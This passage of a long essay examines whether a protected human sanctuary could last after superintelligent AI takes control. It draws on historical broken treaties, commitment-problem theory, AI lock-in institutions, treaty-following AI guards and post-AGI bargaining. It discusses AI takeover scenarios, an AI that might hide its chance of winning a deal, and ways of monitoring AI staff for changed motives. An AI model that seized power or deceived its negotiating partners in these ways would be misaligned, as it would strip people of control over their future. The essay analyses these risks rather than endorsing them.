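These cases cannot give a reliable failure rate, because they are famous partly for how many of the promises failed. They are better evidence of what causes failure. The passage of time alone did little to weaken the promises. The shortest-lived one failed after somebody discovered that the land was valuable, as also happened with the oryx reserve in Oman. Hong Kong is an exception, because China had always known what the city was worth and acted when residents challenged its rule.

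Private citizens were often the first to break the rules. Grant could probably have kept the miners out of the Black Hills for longer, but they were Americans with political support, and the Sioux had no votes. Once enough intruders had arrived, the government treated their presence as something it had to accommodate. Controllers might similarly refuse to authorise an intrusion into a sanctuary but tolerate one by companies or AI systems whose support they needed.

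Divisions within the stronger power sometimes made matters worse, as when Sheridan publicly favoured the settlement that his troops were supposed to prevent. But they also gave the weaker side somewhere to appeal. In September 2023 Brazil's Supreme Court rejected a rule that would have limited Indigenous land claims to places people occupied in 1988. Congress put the rule into law within three months, over the president's veto, but Indigenous groups still had allies in two branches of government and a case to take back to court. The people of Hong Kong had no comparable place to appeal, because China's legislature, which imposed the security law, also has the final say on what Hong Kong's constitution means.

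Publicity helped the Yanomami in 1992 because Brazil was about to host world leaders and wanted their good opinion. Indigenous groups still try to use outside pressure. More than a dozen representatives from four Amazon countries went to a United Nations conference on organised crime in October 2026, according to PBS News' *Criminal networks threaten the Amazon. Indigenous leaders want the UN to act* (2026). Courts were slower and mostly compensated people for losses instead of preventing them. They would be little use to a sanctuary if they took a century to award damages and its residents died in the meantime.

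### How well the comparison fits

In some respects a sanctuary would start worse off than any of these peoples. The Sioux had cavalry when they negotiated, and Hong Kong had banks that China needed. Native Americans became citizens, voted and had the sympathy of some judges, and without these advantages they would probably have recovered much less. A sanctuary's residents would start in roughly the position the Sioux were in by 1877, when they had lost their weapons and horses.

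How much the protector stood to gain by breaking its promise seems to have mattered at least as much as the protected people's leverage. The Sentinelese have almost no leverage and have kept their island, while Hong Kong had a great deal in 1997 and still lost much of its autonomy. A sanctuary would again be in the most danger just after a takeover, because the superintelligence would then have a strong incentive to take Earth's resources, as the United States had to take the Black Hills for their gold.

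The protectors in these cases also had far fewer resources than a superintelligent one would have. The US Army of the 1870s had a few thousand soldiers to patrol the northern plains, and Brazil has to send helicopters into a forest the size of Portugal. Better policing could stop miners at the border. But, as with nature reserves, it does not help when the protector itself breaks the promise, as happened to the Kiowa and Hong Kong, and it could even make the promise easier to break.

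Change would also probably come faster than it did in these cases. The promises that failed mostly lasted for decades because it took that long for settlers to arrive, for China to outgrow Hong Kong, or for a hostile president to win office. If machine industry doubled every few months, the balance of power among controllers could change as much in two years as it did in Hong Kong's first twenty. The controllers would also sooner pass the stage at which they most wanted Earth's resources. A promise kept for the first decade might therefore have outlasted the strongest temptation to break it, whereas the Sioux could not expect settlers to lose interest in gold.

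## What would the people inside keep, and what would they give up?

Even if a protector kept its promise forever, the residents of a sanctuary would have no part in most of the future. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) that humanity will probably end up in this position, comfortable but permanently disempowered.

Nesov expects the comfort because it would be easy to provide. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers get something valuable from them, but a superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no similar reason to make their lives worse. It would need only a slight wish for them to live, like the wish most people would have for an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Keeping humans healthy and safe would take only a fraction of the matter and energy set aside for them, because the technology would already exist.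 Life inside could be about as good as that allotment permitted.

The allotment would stay limited, because no technology can add matter to the universe. Nesov counts about four billion galaxies within reach. People confined to a tiny part of that region could never grow into minds as powerful as the AI systems outside, since a limited amount of matter fits around one star, and a mind spread over several stars would wait years for signals to cross between them. After the stars burned out, a small stock of energy would also run out sooner than a large one, or support fewer people.

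Nesov roughly estimates a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the universe, a 20% chance of extinction and a 1% chance that something warps humanity against its wishes. That leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment. But the chance of a sanctuary for living people must be lower than 77%, because Nesov's "future of humanity" need not include anyone alive today. A stingy AI could let everyone die and later rebuild humanity from genetic data and internet archives, and Nesov would count this as humanity surviving.

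One reader objects that the outcome depends on a very fragile balance. If humans were worth slightly less to the AI than other uses of the same resources, they would die out, and if they were worth slightly more, they would get real power. Whether this is right depends on how the AI values each further gift. Suppose it leaves humans a share x of its resources and gives their interests a weight w. If every extra bit given to humans is worth as much to it as the last, it maximises

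(1 − x) + wx

It then keeps everything if w is below 1 and gives everything away if w is above 1, which leaves no room for a sanctuary. But the first gifts may matter more to it than later ones. If it maximises

(1 − x) + w ln x

the best share is simply x = w, and an AI that cared half as much would give half as much. With a weight of one millionth, it would leave humans a millionth of what it had. If it had the Sun's whole output, that would be over 2,000 times the sunlight Earth receives. Human generosity usually looks more like the second case, but nobody knows which one would describe an AI.

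### Who would be in charge?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues, suggests one way to divide authority between humans and powerful AI. In its scenario, a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. AI systems that people have good reason to trust then take over what Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, while humans keep the policy layer. A president still makes everyday decisions, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup.

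Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a similar division for colonies around other stars. Every colony would have a superintelligent guard, stronger than anything else there, that stopped people from seizing others' territory, endangering the universe or causing suffering on an enormous scale. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves. If all the guards were identical, one bug could affect every colony, but varying their designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. A code with too many rules could block moral progress, while clever people would find ways around one with too few. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only this narrow code.

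Residents of a sanctuary would want the same guarantee, but they would also need protection from their own government. A reader of Astral Codex Ten notes that once people have no labour to withhold, politics alone will set everyone's income, and a government could halve the income of people with the wrong ideology. If a sanctuary's government handed out the protector's allowance, it would have this power over every resident. The protector could instead pay residents directly, but they would then depend even more on the protector.

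### Could people leave?

A right to leave is the simplest safeguard against a bad government, and it matters more if a sanctuary contains many self-governing communities. Survey & Range, a personal blog, traces the idea of such an "archipelago" through the philosophers Robert Nozick and Chandran Kukathas to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. It adds that the need for consent, including a right to exit, greatly complicates the model.

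People can use such a right only if they know about it and can want it. In the discussion under *AI 2040*, one participant suggests adding exit rights to the scenario's rules against slavery and torture, but thinks a rule against brainwashing would be harder to define. Another imagines a religious believer telling an AI assistant, "keep me faithful", and others copying this to prove their loyalty. The first participant expects few people to do this, and proposes banning permanent commitments made without some awareness of what one is giving up. The second participant's fear is more convincing in a small community, where neighbours would notice who had refused.

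The residents would also have to decide whether emigrants could come back. Someone who left, became far more intelligent and returned to visit their parents would have the same abilities as any other outsider. Moravec's retired Earth avoids this by making departure permanent, which protects those who stay but forces anyone who leaves to give up their family. Some people would stay for that reason alone, so the freedom to leave would be a weaker check on a bad government than if emigrants could return.

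### Enhancement, AI and the inspector at the door

A ban on enhancement would protect ordinary residents from becoming a weak minority inside their own refuge, but it would get harder to accept as people lived longer. A reader of *Sanctuary for Humans* points out that most people won't need to store 1,000 years of memories for another 900 years, but will need to eventually.

The same reader fears that if people had full control of their own minds, three brilliant neurologists might spend years designing one careful improvement while a million other people made random changes and gave themselves new mental illnesses. Another participant replies that becoming smarter should be an early option, and that people who are not yet competent to redesign themselves should not lose the chance to do so later. A sanctuary could allow enhancement slowly and require each step to be reversible, but someone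 would then have to examine each step.

A ban on building advanced AI would need much more policing. *AI 2040* proposes enforcing a worldwide ban by finding existing AI chips and moving them to data centres that both superpowers can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips, and that a country would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the rest. But chips and software keep improving, so an AI that now needs a data centre the size of a city might later need only the kind of computer a university owns, which anyone could hide.

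Inspectors in a sanctuary would at first visit a few large buildings, but they would eventually have to search universities and perhaps homes. The protector would have a permanent reason to enter, and rivals who feared a hidden superintelligence would insist that it do so. Freezing computer technology inside the sanctuary would reduce the need for searches, but it would also deprive residents of better medicine and of advisers that could help them understand the protector's proposals. The freeze might also fail if people could learn better methods from outside.

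Nesov mentions that a protector could deny people direct access to the physical world, which would make humanity harmless without altering anyone's mind. People might live inside a computer, for example, where nothing they built could threaten the protector. The protector would then need no inspectors, but it would control everything around the residents. Of all the possible rules on AI, this would probably be the most reassuring to a protector and the most dangerous for residents if the protector changed its mind.

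### When should the protector step in?

Mindplex, an online magazine, illustrates the problem of intervention with an anthropologist called Eve, who visits a people that practises child sacrifice. The elders protest that they know better, but she may call the police anyway. A newly activated superintelligence then studies humanity in much the same way. Most readers will side with Eve, but it is hard to explain why she may overrule the elders if the superintelligence may not overrule humanity.

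A short list of forbidden acts would limit the protector's discretion, but someone would still have to interpret it. *AI 2040* acknowledges that even an advanced AI might need to think hard about what counts as torture or slavery. Self-government also protects people whose wishes nearly everyone else finds appalling. A reader of *Sanctuary for Humans* imagines 0.1% of people using their share of resources to torture copies of a controversial politician, while 95% strongly want them to stop.

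If the protector ignored such cases, outsiders would have a defensible reason to invade. If it could step in whenever it disapproved, it might gradually expand its idea of abuse until it was running the sanctuary. A narrower rule would be to escort out anyone who asked to leave and otherwise not interfere. This would help most adults without requiring a theory of what is good for people, but it would fail young children and digital minds built to be unable to ask. The protector would have to judge those cases itself, so the sanctuary would be more stable if residents agreed to ban the creation of suffering digital minds before outsiders demanded it.

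### Tourists and the news

In *AI 2040*, most of the planet resembles a reserve by 2036. Industrial zones full of robots and tall new residential complexes take up 1% of it, and "Historic & Nature Preserves" cover the other 99%. Paris and Yosemite look much as they did in 2025, but with many more tourists.

*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* discusses the practical problems of running such a sanctuary. Tourists need new infrastructure, which changes the places they come to see. Buildings and paths need repair, and much of the knowledge required to maintain them is not in any digital record. Somebody must also decide which neighbourhoods to preserve and what to do about people who refuse to move. The essay also raises the possibility that residents would be paid for living typical human lives. If visitors paid for the sanctuary, residents could come under pressure to stay picturesque, and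 the protector might object if a village wanted to replace its old houses.

Keeping visitors out would avoid this pressure, and it has helped protect the people of North Sentinel Island from disease. But it would also remove potential witnesses, so a protector could mistreat the people inside without other controllers finding out.

Outside media present a similar choice. Without them, residents would not know what they could gain by leaving, but unrestricted access would expose them to persuasion by much cleverer minds. A filter could remove the most manipulative material, but a protector that ran the filter alone could also remove news of its own misconduct. Residents would be safer if several controllers supplied news and each could expose the others' lies.

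### How many people can stay?

A sanctuary of fixed size also has to limit its population eventually. At 1% growth a year, numbers multiply a hundredfold in

ln 100 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 463 years

The table gives each of eight billion people an equal share of all of Earth's land, including Antarctica, and of all the sunlight Earth absorbs.

| Years at 1% growth | Population | Land per person | Absorbed sunlight per person |
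|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 18,600 m² | 15 million watts |
| 463 | 800 billion | 186 m² | 150,000 watts |
| 926 | 80 trillion | 1.9 m² | 1,500 watts |
| 1,389 | 8 quadrillion | 0.02 m² | 15 watts |

The last row is impossible because a human body uses more energy than that. The food supply would limit the population much earlier. If farms turned a thousandth of their sunlight into food, the population could outgrow the supply after about 500 years, even if farms covered all of Earth's land and oceans. More territory would only delay the shortage. Giving the residents all of the Sun's light, 2.2 billion times as much as Earth gets, would delay it by about 2,160 years.

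Growth of 1% could be possible despite falling birth rates if medicine ended ageing, because hardly anyone would die. With no deaths, one child per couple would at most double the population, while two per couple would add a similar number of people every generation without end. A small group that grows faster than the rest can also become a large share of the population. If 99% of residents kept their numbers steady and the other 1% grew by 2% a year, the two groups would be equal in size after about 232 years.

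The residents would therefore have to choose between limiting births, sending people away and accepting smaller shares. Someone would have to enforce birth limits, and a protector that controlled fertility could shrink the population as easily as hold it steady. If the population grew by 1% a year, emigration would mean finding new homes for 80 million people a year, or about 220,000 a day, and outsiders would have to be willing to take them. Smaller shares would need no enforcement if each family divided a fixed holding among its own children. But the children of large families would then be poor because of their parents' choice, and would have a strong reason to sell land or demand more.

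### How unequal may a safe world be?

Keeping everyone safe would not settle who gets the rest of the universe. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, people receive claims on space, which they can sell or exchange for property on Earth. One reader estimates that each claim covers about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or four-tenths of a galaxy by Nesov's count. Those who are rich when AI arrives can buy other people's claims, which turns today's wealth into permanent inequality. *AI 2040* treats this as a tolerable flaw in a wonderful future.

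*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) replies that the flaw matters because people with more energy can live longer. Someone with a thousand galaxies could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The essay adds that people who expect their present wealth to decide their place forever will take reckless risks to get rich first, and will oppose safety measures that might delay them.

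It proposes banning the sale of these claims, as many countries ban the sale of organs. It compares the epilogue's plan to the privatisation of Russian industry, in which ordinary people received shares and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. One reader of *AI 2040* doubts that the rich could repeat this with galaxies, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Nobody knows what people would charge for a distant galaxy they had no plans for, so an initial ban on sales seems wise, and later generations could relax it.

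The essay's second proposal would allocate only the space within 1,000 light years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to some future competition or public process. The first region would be a thousandth of the volume within 10,000 light years, so an unfair first allocation would affect little of the total. A reader objects that people could win the later rounds by cloning themselves, and the author suggests counting all of a person's clones as one claimant.

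This dispute rests on the assumption that property rights survive. Simon Lermen, in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), thinks that assumption shows a lack of imagination about the future. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the conditions for inequality to keep growing without limit, including that humans still own most capital and that everyone respects private property at any scale.

Even if property rights survived, residents of a sanctuary would be much poorer than the underclass in this dispute. One person in *AI 2040* would start with four-tenths of a galaxy. If a galaxy has a hundred billion stars like the Sun, that share would produce about 9 × 10^19 times the light that reaches Earth, far more energy than everyone in an Earth-sized sanctuary would have combined.

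### An acceptable floor, or a surrender?

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* argues that people worry too much about being left behind, because even if a few oligarchs own the future, everyone else will be fine. It jokes that since Anthropic's Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies. The serious case behind the joke is that nearly everything people now enjoy fits on one planet, and a secure home there would be far better than extinction. Even the reply to *AI 2040* says the future described in *AI 2040* would be cause for gratitude, and ranks it among the best 5% of likely outcomes.

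But one man's pledge of a moon is a weak guarantee, and owning a moon would not give anyone a say in what happened elsewhere. The Slow Panic's *The Solved World*, an online newsletter essay, argues more fundamentally that if a superintelligence has to preserve areas of human self-determination on purpose, it has already decided the conditions under which people are free. The essay calls these areas "enclosures", however large and comfortable they are.

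Nesov's follow-up essay, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, argues that people could still make their own decisions in a world run by superintelligence, just as they do now even though the laws of physics carry out everything they do. To find out what someone would really choose, the AI could consider many possible histories of that person's life, excluding any in which a superintelligence or a swindler had manipulated them. If the AI replaced the person's judgement with its own, it would no longer be following the person's judgement.

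A protector is only partly comparable to gravity, because it has goals and can change the rules. One reader also expects people to lose their agency by deferring to AI so much that they stop developing their own skills, perhaps including self-control. A sanctuary that limited AI advice might preserve those skills better than a world full of helpful machines, but residents would have to accept more mistakes, including fatal ones.

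Nesov expects permanent disempowerment but does not recommend settling for it. If AI would give humanity a tiny share of the universe within ten years, people could probably get far more by waiting, even if they waited 1,000 years to build superintelligence. This is the best argument that accepting a sanctuary gives up too much, but it applies only while humans can still wait. Once a superintelligence has taken over, refusing a planet would not get them a larger share.

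Before then, asking for a minimum could make it easier for others to treat that minimum as enough. The reply to *AI 2040* warns that politicians repeating "a permanent underclass is fine as long as everyone is rich" could easily drop the second half. "Humans should at least keep Earth" could similarly turn into "humans should keep only Earth".

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. A sanctuary's border should be an exception, since residents could hardly feel safe if their right to Earth expired. But a charter could guarantee them Earth permanently and leave their claim to the rest of the universe to be decided later. Controllers who already had the rest of the universe would have little reason to sign such a charter, so people would need to get that claim recognized as undecided while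 they still had something to bargain with.

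## What could make the protection last?

Most of the promises that strong powers made to weaker peoples failed after the strong side's power or interests changed. These failures came from a commitment problem: one side will later have a reason to break the agreement, and nobody will be able to stop it. The same problem makes it hard to bargain with an increasingly powerful AI, and political scientists have studied it as a cause of war.

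*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other. Dealing with each other for years wouldn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Residents of a sanctuary would be in the same position if their protector could destroy them in one attack.

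This distrust can arise without secrets or bad intentions. Before the First World War, German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise never to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, to give its neighbours less reason to attack early. But a stronger Russia could have got its way there without a war, and everyone expected it to. As Fearon explains, a declining power may attack because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

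Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for when this happens. Let Δ be the rise in the growing side's chance of winning a war, and d the fraction of the disputed wealth that a war would destroy. If both sides are very patient, the declining side does better by fighting now whenever

Δ × (1 − d) > d

If a war would destroy 20% of the wealth, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make the declining side fight. If war would destroy half, no rise is large enough, and that side accepts worse terms instead.

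This model assumes that the declining side can still fight. As long as several states or AI systems can fight, the main danger is war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack before one state develops superintelligence. Once humans can't fight, a further shift in power leads to a broken promise rather than a war.

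A protector could also break its promise without becoming stronger. Powell counts one Congress's inability to bind the next as a commitment problem, and a protector can't bind its future self either. It might sincerely promise people Earth forever, then think about ethics for two centuries and decide that humans would be better off as software. A rival might overthrow it, or its engineers might replace its AI with a newer system that interprets the promise differently.

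Small concessions can be dangerous for the same reason. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Residents of a sanctuary should be similarly reluctant to give outsiders control of even a few of their satellites or a small part of their water supply.

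Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving up some of its new strength, if this persuades others not to attack it. A future protector could likewise put some of its weapons under joint control while it still feared its rivals. After defeating them, it would no longer have this reason to share control, so someone would need to have already set up a body that could enforce the protection.

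### Building an institution that keeps its word

AI might make such a sheriff possible. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that if we had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, people could build institutions that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years. One such goal could be to protect a human sanctuary.

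Human institutions have been much less durable. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, when it lost a war. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, but Egyptians gradually went back to the others after his death. Officials and soldiers also sometimes overthrow the governments they serve. An AI-run institution would not have to rely on people who die or rebel.

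The sanctuary's founders would first have to record what they wanted. Written laws leave out too much, and later readers can't ask the people who wrote them to fill the gaps. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers, for example, what they think of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds, either scans of human brains or AI systems that have discussed a huge range of cases with the founders. Later officials could then consult a mind that understood the purpose of the rules.

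Computers could preserve these records almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any copy that disagreed with the majority. Suppose a charter takes up a million bits, each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping in a year, and a computer corrects the copies annually. With three copies, about three million errors would remain uncorrected over a million years. With nine copies, the chance of even one such error would be roughly one in eight, and with 21 it would be below one in a quadrillion. These figures assume that errors are independent, so the institution would also keep the copies far apart to prevent one fire or earthquake from damaging several at once.

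The institution would then need AI staff who acted on the charter. Finnveden and colleagues think this requires only a fairly easy version of the alignment problem. The staff could be about as capable as humans, and they could be slow and wasteful, because a dominant institution could ban competitors. Their values would only need to be close to the founders'. Nobody has solved even this version, though, and Finnveden and colleagues warn that failure would probably lead to rule by misaligned AI.

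Well-aligned staff might still change as they learned about the world. To limit this, the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier, well-tested state. For a difficult decision it could start fresh copies of the original judge, give each the evidence in a different order and have them compare conclusions. Other AI systems would supervise those that had learned the most, test them in simulated emergencies and look inside their networks for changed motives. (If the AI systems had feelings, resetting and testing them like this could be very cruel.)

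Finally, the institution would need to survive its enemies. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and armed it, it could outproduce any opponent. It could also prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that even assigning an AI to watch each human would use only a small part of a rich future economy, although they think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

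They are especially confident about a million years or more on Earth, because an institution could get there by simply stopping all change. That is still extremely ambitious. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a sanctuary could have a yearly risk of collapse of only

ln 2 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 7 × 10^-7

or about one in 1.4 million. The yearly rate at which Amazonian governments have rolled back protection of their reserves is over 3,000 times higher.

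Humans are also more fragile than the machines guarding them. Finnveden and colleagues use an estimate that natural disasters have a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. AI systems with nuclear power could easily outlast the dust from an asteroid or a supervolcano, but people need crops. The guards would therefore have to deflect asteroids and store several years of food.

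### How a permanent charter could go wrong

The argument that an institution could last a million years applies to one with no serious rivals. A protector that controlled a fifth of the solar system could stay fully committed to its promise and still lose a war. Finnveden and colleagues think getting the major powers to agree would be much harder than paying for the institution. They are also unsure about computer security, since concentrating power in one system might let a single hack cause damage worldwide. Alien civilisations could be stronger than any institution from Earth, but they probably won't appear for billions of years.

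Staff could also disagree about what the charter meant. Suppose it protects "humans", and after 500 years some residents have edited their genes or moved into computers. If the fresh judges' verdicts depend on the order in which they hear the arguments, the charter is unclear, and error correction won't help. A central court could settle the question for everyone, but the residents would then depend on that court.

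An institution's goals may also come to conflict. Finnveden and colleagues describe one that aims to stay in power, obey its population and avoid interfering with what people believe. If the people come to want it gone, it must give up one of these goals. A sanctuary's guards would face this choice if residents voted to dismiss them after a clever campaign by outsiders.

The worst danger is that the charter works as its founders intended, but they were wrong. They might, for example, forbid emigration or give a council of their descendants power over everyone else. A cautious institution could ban philosophical research that threatened to change its values, and so might never discover that it was mistreating anyone. Controllers with no interest in humans could also use the same methods to prevent anyone from ever setting up a sanctuary.

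Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution resistant to all changes except those made in a few ways its founders approve of, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection. For a sanctuary, this could mean that residents could amend their own laws but outsiders couldn't shrink the territory. The founders could also start with guarantees designed to last a few decades and strengthen them as they learned more. But residents would be at risk during those decades, which would probably include the time when controllers most wanted Earth.

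### Rivals who insure each other

The major powers might agree on a guarantee because none of them knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares this to house insurance, which you can only buy before lightning strikes.

Forethought's main example is a contest between the United States and China in which each has a 50% chance of taking control of nearly everything. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. Forethought assumes that both sides value each tenfold increase in resources equally, so r units are worth log₁₀ r. Winning is then worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as having 100 units for certain.

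Now suppose they agree in advance that the winner will leave the loser 1%, or 100 units. Winning is then worth log₁₀ 9,900, or 3.996, and losing is worth 2. The average rises to 2.998, which is as good as having 995 units for certain. Promising to give up 1% of what it might win therefore makes each side's prospects almost ten times better.

The table extends the example to other shares. The stronger side would do better to refuse if its chance of winning is higher than the figure in the last column.

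| Share the winner leaves the loser | Certain amount that would be as good, at even odds | Stronger side refuses above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its last unit | 100 | – |
| 0.1% | 316 | 99.96% |
| 1% | 995 | 99.8% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 92.5% |

An even split is the best deal for both sides while they are evenly matched, but a small guarantee remains acceptable for much longer. A government that was 99% sure of winning would reject an even split but still accept a 1% guarantee. This is encouraging for a sanctuary, which would need far less than 1% of the solar system. But if the contest was over Earth's industry, a guarantee of the planet would be a large share, and the two sides would have to agree on it earlier.

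Waiting makes agreement less valuable on average. Forethought measures the possible gain as the number of the 10,000 units left over after each side gets just enough to prefer a deal. At even odds, the gain is 9,800. If news moves the odds to 90:10 in either direction, it falls to 6,016, and at 99:1 it is 879. Both sides can therefore expect the gain to probably shrink, even though neither knows which side the news will favor. Even a side already ahead could benefit from an early deal if the weaker side offered good enough terms.

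This depends on the parties being risk-averse, meaning they would accept a smaller certain amount over a gamble with a higher average payoff. A party that valued every unit equally would gain nothing from insurance. Most governments are probably risk-averse about losing everything, but an AI whose only goal was to build as many computers as possible might not be.

The insurance also covers only the parties who sign. A deal between two governments could give the losing side's leaders a comfortable estate but leave out its citizens and everyone in countries that had no chance of winning. Ordinary people would need the agreement to name them, and would have to press for this while governments still needed their support.

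In theory, humans could make a similar deal with an AI that was unsure whether it could take over. They might promise it some of the solar system if it failed, and in return the AI would promise to leave them Earth if it succeeded. But humans would have to be able to trust the AI's promise, and the AI might hide how likely it was to win.

### Signing the deal and keeping it

A party that agrees to a deal as insurance against losing no longer needs that insurance once it has won. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objects that powerful parties have often broken their deals, and that nobody should assume post-AGI deals would be different. Forethought accepts that ordinary sanctions wouldn't restrain a country that could defeat everyone else, and considers several ways to stop such a country from breaking its deal.

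The rivals could grow at the same rate and inspect each other, so that no single breach was decisive and the other side could always punish it. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles so that both stayed vulnerable. An arrangement between the rivals could fail if one side secretly made a breakthrough. It also requires both rivals to survive, so it is more useful for preventing either from winning than for restraining one that has already won.

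Each side could instead hand some of its weapons to AI systems designed to enforce the deal even against that side. Or the rivals could jointly build a separate army, run by AI systems that both had inspected. Nobody has been able to set up a world police force like this, partly because whoever captured it would rule the world. An AI force might be harder to capture or bribe, but only if its makers could prove that it had no hidden loyalties. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

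### Reasons to wait

People who make permanent agreements early will know much less than people who make them later. Forethought worries that they might trade away enormous future wealth because they can't yet imagine a use for it. They could not earn it back once AI does all the work. Forethought suggests testing whether people understand what they are signing, letting a wiser AI cancel badly judged deals, and limiting anyone's stake to perhaps 10% of their future resources.

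Another option is to let agreements expire. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. It also gives the example of Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat's members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which made other countries more willing to join the United States in it. But a side that has become much stronger by the renewal date can demand far better terms, so both sides may race to be the stronger one.

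GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* explains that the prospect of radical change gives people a reason to make agreements in advance, but also makes it hard to know what to agree on. A commenter on finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), the forum version of Forethought's argument, suggests agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser people or AI systems to apply them fairly later. That would avoid many of the mistakes a detailed charter might contain, but a protector that had changed its mind could easily interpret the principles to suit itself.

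Other commenters think Forethought is proposing the wrong agreement. One wants the United States and China to build a single superintelligence that represents both sides' values, because two separate powers might fight or threaten each other. Another says that countries willing to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to do it safely. If such a delay were possible, it would be better for ordinary people than a sanctuary, since they would keep their leverage in the meantime.

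None of this is a good reason to delay guaranteeing Earth to humanity. A generous controller can add more later if humanity decides that Earth was too little, but without the guarantee, people may not survive long enough to ask for more.

### Which design prevents which failure?

A charter could combine several safeguards, each of which deals with a different way for a sanctuary to fail.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
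|---|---|---|
| Several protectors | One protector changes its mind or loses power | Any one of them may turn hostile |
| AI guards bound to the charter | A protector orders an attack | The owner may retrain or replace them |
| Buffer zones and heat limits | Neighbours cause harm without crossing the border | Wide buffers take up a lot of space |
| An endowment | The protector withholds supplies | Wealth may attract thieves |
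| More than one site | A local disaster or attack | One decision may close every site |
| Claims nobody can sell | Residents lose the land by trade | People can't use it to pay for urgent needs |

The number of protectors matters most if they are likely to change. Suppose each has a 10% chance of turning against the sanctuary within a century, independently of the others. With five protectors, the chance that all of them turn is 0.001%, that a majority do is 0.9%, and that at least one does is 41%. Five protectors are therefore much safer than one if the others can stop a single attacker, but more dangerous if they can't. Since killing residents may be far easier than defending them, the protectors should ideally agree to keep weapons away from Earth and allow only a joint force near it. They should also use differently designed AI systems, because identical ones could all fail together.

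Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose a way to build AI guards that would obey their government except when an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, the AI would consider whether the action was legal. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions whether AI systems can really reflect on the law in this way. Maas and Olasunkanmi also recognise that governments might look for loopholes in the treaty and resist inspections that could reveal their secrets.

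Such a guard would need a duty to defend the sanctuary as well as a duty not to attack it, because an AI that merely refused to join an invasion could do nothing while another army carried it out. But guards that always retaliated would also be dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)* warns that AI systems able to make binding commitments could encourage extortion and brinkmanship, and leave people unable to back out. If a faulty sensor reported an attack on Earth, somebody would need to be able to stop the response.

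Heat limits would be among the easiest rules to check, because satellites can measure how much heat a planet gives off. A charter could limit all energy use on Earth to 0.1% of the sunlight the planet absorbs, or 1.2 × 10^14 watts. That is six times what the world uses now, but the waste heat would warm the surface by only about 0.07°C.

A buffer zone in space has to be wider to protect against faster weapons. A rock moving at 30 km per second would take over three and a half hours to arrive from as far away as the Moon. A missile at 90% of the speed of light would arrive soon after the light from its launch, so the warning would be only a ninth of the time light takes to cover the distance. An hour's warning would therefore require a zone reaching nine light-hours from Earth, more than twice as far out as Neptune. Controllers would be unlikely to leave that much space empty, so the protectors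 would have to inspect the industry inside it.

An endowment should consist mainly of things the residents physically hold. Shares in the machine economy might make them rich, but whoever ran that economy could cancel the shares. Energy would be the easy part, because solar panels that turned a fifth of their sunlight into electricity could meet the world's present energy demand from less than half a percent of Earth's land. Residents would also need to make their own medicines, spare parts and computer chips, even if these were decades behind what outsiders could supply, so that nobody could force new terms on them by cutting off supplies.

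Extra sites would help protect against accidents. If three sites each had an independent 10% chance of being destroyed within a century, the chance of losing all three would be 0.1%. But if a single protector guarded them all and had a 10% chance of abandoning humans, the overall risk would still be at least 10%, so different protectors should guard different sites. A second site could keep humanity alive if the first were destroyed, but it would save the people at the first only if it had room for them and somebody could move them in time.

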